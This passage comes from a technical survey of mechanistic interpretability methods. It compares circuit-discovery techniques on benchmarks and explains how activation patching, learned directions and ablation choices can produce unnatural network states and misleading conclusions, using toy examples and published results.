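| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, interpolated inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching, interpolated activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The interpolated versions average the gradient at five points between the original and altered runs, which helps when the response is curved, as in the attention example. Mueller and colleagues found that the version with interpolated inputs performed best on average across tasks.

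Exact patching did best on GPT-2 small but did badly elsewhere, even though the other methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts with it because it is so slow. They also point out that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

Information Flow Routes did much better than chance on GPT-2 small but no better than random edges on Gemma and Llama. This is partly because the benchmark patches everything outside the circuit with activations from an altered prompt. That favours methods that look for differences between the original and altered prompts, and penalises a method that also includes edges used in both. On the known-circuit test, which checks only whether the chosen edges belong to the circuit, Information Flow Routes matched one of the three gradient methods and came close to another.

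A public competition later in 2025 brought modest gains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that entries equalled or beat earlier methods on most tasks they attempted. One entry averaged the scores of several methods. Another recalculated each edge's effect on resampled prompts and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. This reduces noise, but it could also remove an edge whose effect really depends on the input, as in the exclusive-or systems. No method was reliable everywhere. For example, one that scores whole paths reached 0.02 on GPT-2 small but only 0.57 on Qwen.

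The competition also used a second score, the average of f itself, on which GPT-2 circuits reached 2.43. These circuits do the task better than the full model, which can happen when a circuit leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers. Such a circuit may be useful for finding what helps the model, but it describes the model's behavior poorly.

Faithfulness also tests only whether the circuit is sufficient. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add a test of necessity, which patches the circuit and leaves the rest of the model intact. A circuit that omits the backup heads can be faithful but fail this test. They also check how much the same patch hurts performance on other tasks, since removing general-purpose heads would hurt almost all of them.

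Their own method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of heads have the largest joint effect, starting with large sets and shrinking them. Patching a name mover together with its backups exposes an effect that neither has alone. Across five tasks and three models, JuntaLearner did better than gradient methods on measures of whether the heads were necessary for the task and how well other tasks were preserved. It did at least as well on these measures as patching each head separately, and the computation it needs does not grow with the number of heads.

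All of these methods return a list of components or edges. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), it still largely takes human analysis to work out what each component does, such as that one head detects a repeated name and another copies the other name.

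## When patching creates states the network never reaches

A patched run mixes activations from two inputs, and the network may never produce that mixture on its own. The patch can then change the output through a route that has no effect in ordinary runs.

### Two units that always move together

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give an example with four units. The network's decision depends on whether y is positive, where

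y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

Units h₁ and h₂ have equal activations on every input, so their contributions always cancel, and the decision really depends on h₃ and h₄. One input gives the state (1, 1, 1, 1) and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1). An experimenter runs the first input and copies in activations from the second:

| Units copied from the second input | Resulting state | y |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
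| h₂ | (1, 3, 1, 1) | −1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | (3, 3, 1, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ and h₄ | (1, 1, −1, −1) | −1 |

Patching h₂ alone reproduces the second input's output exactly. The causal edge from h₂ to y is real, since changing h₂ changes y, but it does not explain why the two inputs lead to different decisions. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

But unnatural combinations are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural values of two units fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that if dependence between units rules out any combination of their individual values, swapping single units will sometimes produce an unnatural state.

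They also measured how far interventions push language models' activations from natural ones, using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one cloud must move to turn it into another. They tested three techniques: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned part of the activation. In all three, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural sets were from each other. Unnatural states are therefore common, but the conclusions drawn from them may still be correct.

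### Harmless and misleading cases

Some departures from the network's normal states don't affect its output. If the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and v is a vector for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v has no effect. Similarly, if later layers use only a variable's sign, a patch that replaces 4 with 2 has no effect on them, even if 2 never normally occurs alongside the other activations. Whether a departure is harmless depends on the researcher's claim, because a patch that doesn't change the output may still change a layer in between and mislead someone studying that layer.

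A patch can also produce the expected output through the wrong units. In another example from Grant and colleagues, three units feed an output that indicates class A if their sum is positive and class B otherwise. The experimenter takes the average difference between the two classes in the previous layer and adds it to two class B inputs.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
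| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch changes the network's output from B to A for both B inputs. For the first input it works through unit 3, which is inactive on all the natural inputs, while for the second it works through unit 1, as a natural A input can. An experimenter who recorded only the output would count both as successes.

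The side effects may also appear only later. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context signal. The signal normally has to exceed 1.25 before the network can answer C, but after the patch to the first B input, 0.75 is enough. Tests with context signals below 0.75 would not reveal this change, and nobody can test every context.

### Directions found by training

Networks often spread a piece of information across many units, so that it corresponds to a direction in the space of activations rather than to one unit. Researchers can patch only the part of an activation that lies along a direction v of length 1:

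patched h = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

where h′ is the activation on the other input. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds v by training, adjusting it until the patch produces the output the researchers want.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that this training can combine two unrelated directions. One differs between the inputs but has no connection to the output. The other could change the output but normally stays constant. They illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

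x → (x, 0, x) → y = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal passes through h₃. Unit h₁ also holds x but doesn't affect the output, and h₂ is 0 for every input. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2h₂ + h₃ = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ alone gives the same output, but the first patch changes the output only by making h₂ nonzero, which no input does.

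Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. The S-inhibition heads pass the name movers information about which of the two names came first. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but earlier circuit analysis had found no significant role for it. This MLP compresses 3,072 hidden activations to 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its hidden layer cannot affect its output. The researchers trained one direction in this hidden layer and another in the residual stream, and patched each between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. Above 100 percent, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

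| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything downstream, so there they removed the part that the name movers' queries ignore.)

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the activation that cannot influence the output by itself, and replacing the whole activation slightly helped the model. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They consider the residual stream safer to patch because everything the model computes at that position passes through it, whereas a signal can bypass the MLP.

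### Replies to the warning

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, object to the word "illusion". They see these results as facts about the geometry of activations. Natural activations usually vary partly in directions that the next layer ignores, so even a good direction can have a disconnected part. In the three-unit network, they remove the disconnected part of h₃. Patching along what remains raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct answer.

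The same calculation gives 2.6 for the suspect direction, a better result than the correct direction gets. If we first rescale what remains to length 1, both directions give 5. This removes the gap that Wu and colleagues point to, although they write that rescaling would strengthen their objection. With or without rescaling, the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in the toy network, because rotating the coordinates of its hidden layer swaps the directions' roles.

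The GPT-2 result does not depend on this test alone, since patching the whole MLP also failed. Wu and colleagues also consider the result weak because the patch made the model choose the other name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often share such a signal, and that three components with effects this large would together change the answer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got 4 percent for the MLP and 70 percent for the residual stream. Both groups' results suggest that the model does not keep the order of the names in this MLP. A researcher who relied on logits might have concluded that it does, a mistake that counting changed answers would have prevented.

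Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, where they trained directions to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This evidence is less convincing because each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, as Wu and colleagues point out.

This kind of error can also occur without a normally silent direction. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical language model that correctly continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". One direction in its activations distinguishes men from women, and another controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Patching along a direction halfway between them can make the subject's gender change the verb to "are", as if the model used gender to choose the verb. Because the gender and verb directions both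 vary in ordinary use, a search for silent units would not expose the error. Sutter and colleagues used training to find such false features in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

*Whose Effect Is It?* suggests comparing the effect of a learned direction with that of the whole activation at the same place. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of the activation add up to the effect of the whole. In the three-unit network, the directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) change the output by +4, −4 and +4, for a total of +4. A direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the rest of the activation moves the output the other way. By this standard, the MLP direction is clearly suspect, and even the residual stream direction is somewhat inflated, with an effect of 140.7 percent against 123.6 percent for the whole activation.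 But the suspect direction in the three-unit network would pass this check, because its effect of +4 equals that of the whole activation.

Much of the excess comes from training the direction with the usual objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. On movie reviews, one learned direction just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training directions to match the effect of replacing the entire input, instead of maximising their own effect, removed most of the excess across the models tested.

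### What an experiment can distinguish

Avoiding unnatural states can also make an experiment less able to distinguish between explanations. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, define an experiment's reachable set as all the internal states that its interventions produce, whether or not the network would produce them unaided. If two explanations predict the same output in every one of these states, the experiment can't distinguish them. The differences that an experiment can't detect make up its blind space.

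Suppose B normally copies A, and both are 0 in the clean run. One explanation of the output is y = a + b, and another is y = a + b + a(b − a).

| Intervention | State (a, b) | First explanation | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 1 and let B recompute | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Set B to 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 1 and hold B at 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The extra term is zero whenever A is at its clean value or B has the value A would give it. Patching one component at a time reaches only such states. To tell the explanations apart, the experimenter has to set A to a new value and keep B from updating to match. This creates the same kind of mismatch that made h₂ look important.

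Kadu and colleagues calculate how much of an explanation patching can leave undetermined when the connections are linear and the explanation is a polynomial of degree three or less. With two components, such a polynomial has 10 coefficients, and patching one component at a time provides at most 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 independent constraints, so at least 30 percent of the coefficients remain undetermined. With five components, there are 56 coefficients and at most 16 constraints, so at least 71 percent remain undetermined. Less is left undetermined with other kinds of connection. If a normalisation step lies between the two components, only terms of degree five or more can remain undetermined, and with a softmax, the function that sets attention weights, no terms can.

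In 185 runs on trained models (GPT-2 small and two Qwen models), single patches could in principle distinguish all the polynomials, because the second component's recomputed values scattered around the line instead of lying exactly on it. But single patches still gave only weak evidence. In 171 of the runs, the hidden term's mean square was over ten times larger when the researchers patched both components together.

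Their proposed test asks whether B's effect stays the same after A changes. If Y(u, v) is the output with A set to u and B set to v, and 0 stands for a component's clean output, they calculate

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

T is 0 if the two effects add. With u = v = 1 in the example above, T is 0 under the first explanation and 1 under the rival.

On the Mary and John circuit, with an S-inhibition head as A and a name mover as B, T was typically 2.6 percent of the name mover's usual effect. The largest value in a typical run was 17 percent. A cubic model fitted to single patches predicted T with a median error of 7.45 logits, far worse than the 0.01 from guessing zero.

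T was also small in a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts. But the comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive because most of their values were too close to rounding error, so Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory. The test also forces the name mover's output to a chosen value, so it cannot show whether the S-inhibition head changes that output, which is how the two heads are supposed to interact in the circuit.

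### Subcircuits that pass the same tests

Even experiments on whole circuits can leave several candidate circuits. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* treats each subcircuit it examines in a toy network as a single component and the rest of the network as its environment. It then transplants either the subcircuit or its environment between a clean run, which gives the correct output, and a corrupted run, which doesn't.

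| Score | Transplant | Result that earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Clean subcircuit into the corrupted run | The correct output returns |
| Necessity | Corrupted subcircuit into the clean run | The correct output disappears |
| Completeness | Clean environment into the corrupted run | The correct output does not return |
| Independence | Corrupted environment into the clean run | The correct output remains |

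Several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only subcircuit 34 had the top score for both completeness and independence. Sufficiency and independence can differ, even though both nominally test a clean subcircuit in a corrupted environment, because the part that the experimenter does not transplant recomputes in response to the transplanted part.

Number 34 has several variants with the same units but different connections, and these tied on all four scores, probably because a transplant replaces the activations of units, which the variants share. Telling them apart would require changing individual connections or, as the post suggests, studying the weights. The comparison used only four inputs to a very small network, so it shows that such ties can happen but not how often they do.

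### Better replacement values

An experimenter who removes a component must put another value in its place. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes two kinds of damage this can do. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried, and only this loss measures the component's importance. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may indicate a different input or be inconsistent with the other activations.

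The common replacements all risk spoofing. Zero may be far outside the component's usual range. The average may be a value the component never takes, as when a unit that is always −1 or 1 averages 0. Resampling uses the component's activation on another, randomly chosen input, which is natural by itself but may not fit the rest of the state.

Optimal ablation instead searches for the constant a* that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones:

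a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x; A = a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the model's normal prediction, M(x; A = a) is its prediction with component A set to a, and L measures the difference between them. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. The expected damage from a random replacement is an average over the constants it might draw, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

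For the median component of GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, replacing the output with the optimal constant did 11 percent as much damage as replacing it with zero, 18 percent as much as resampling it and 33 percent as much as replacing it with its average. Most of the damage from the usual methods was therefore spoofing. The choice of method also affects comparisons between whole circuits. Under the other methods, automated searches found circuits that were smaller than the hand-made one and did 84 to 85 percent less damage. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size did only 29 percent less.

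But the optimal constant may not be a value the unit naturally takes, and it cannot solve the problem of units that move together. In the four-unit example, the best constant for h₂ under a squared-error loss is 2, halfway between its two values. The output is then 0 for both inputs, so h₂ still looks essential.

A researcher could instead patch such units as a group. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into parts that share as little mutual information as possible. Units h₁ and h₂ would belong in the same part. Because the parts are nearly independent, a patch that recombines them is less likely to produce a state the network never reaches.

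For learned directions, Grant and colleagues add a penalty during training. They collect natural activations that have the properties the patched one should have, and average them to get a target t. They then penalise the patched activation p for differing from t in distance or angle:

penalty = ½‖p − t‖² − ½cos(p, t)

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this penalty a small weight made patched activations more natural without reducing the patch's success rate. On artificial data with ten classes, training with only a version of the penalty cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on classes outside the training set. Grant and colleagues warn that smaller departures reduce the risk of using a hidden pathway but do not eliminate it. They have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

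### Changing only the input

The most thorough way to keep every state natural is to change only the input and never edit the activations directly. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, suppresses a group of units by gradually changing the input and letting the unaltered network recompute its activations. If another unit's activation changes significantly along the way, Bleher draws an edge from the group to that unit. Every state is then one the network produces for some input, though not necessarily an input it would receive in use.

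Bleher tried this on small networks that sort points in a plane by quadrant. In one hand-built network, four units in the first layer detect whether x and y are positive or negative, and later units identify the quadrant. For points with x and y both positive, as the suppression increased, the first edges to appear connected that quadrant's unit to the two matching detectors. The method's results also matched those of circuit-finding methods such as ACDC on the edges that both could represent. However, the graphs of untrained networks were about as large as those of trained ones, so a graph's size isn't evidence that training produced its structure.

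The edges between the quadrant unit and its detectors run in both directions, although a later layer can't affect an earlier one. The only way to suppress the quadrant unit is to move the point, which changes the detectors too. Because the input is a common cause of both, an edge in this graph does not establish that one unit affects another. Patching was meant to remove this confounding.

In the four-unit network, moving from the first input to the second raises h₂ from 1 to 3 and lowers y from 1 to −1. The method could therefore link h₂ to y, even though the change in y comes from h₃ and h₄. An experimenter might find another input that changes h₂ but not h₃ or h₄, which would correctly show no change in y. But no input changes h₂ without changing h₁, so measuring the effect of h₂ alone requires a state the network never reaches.
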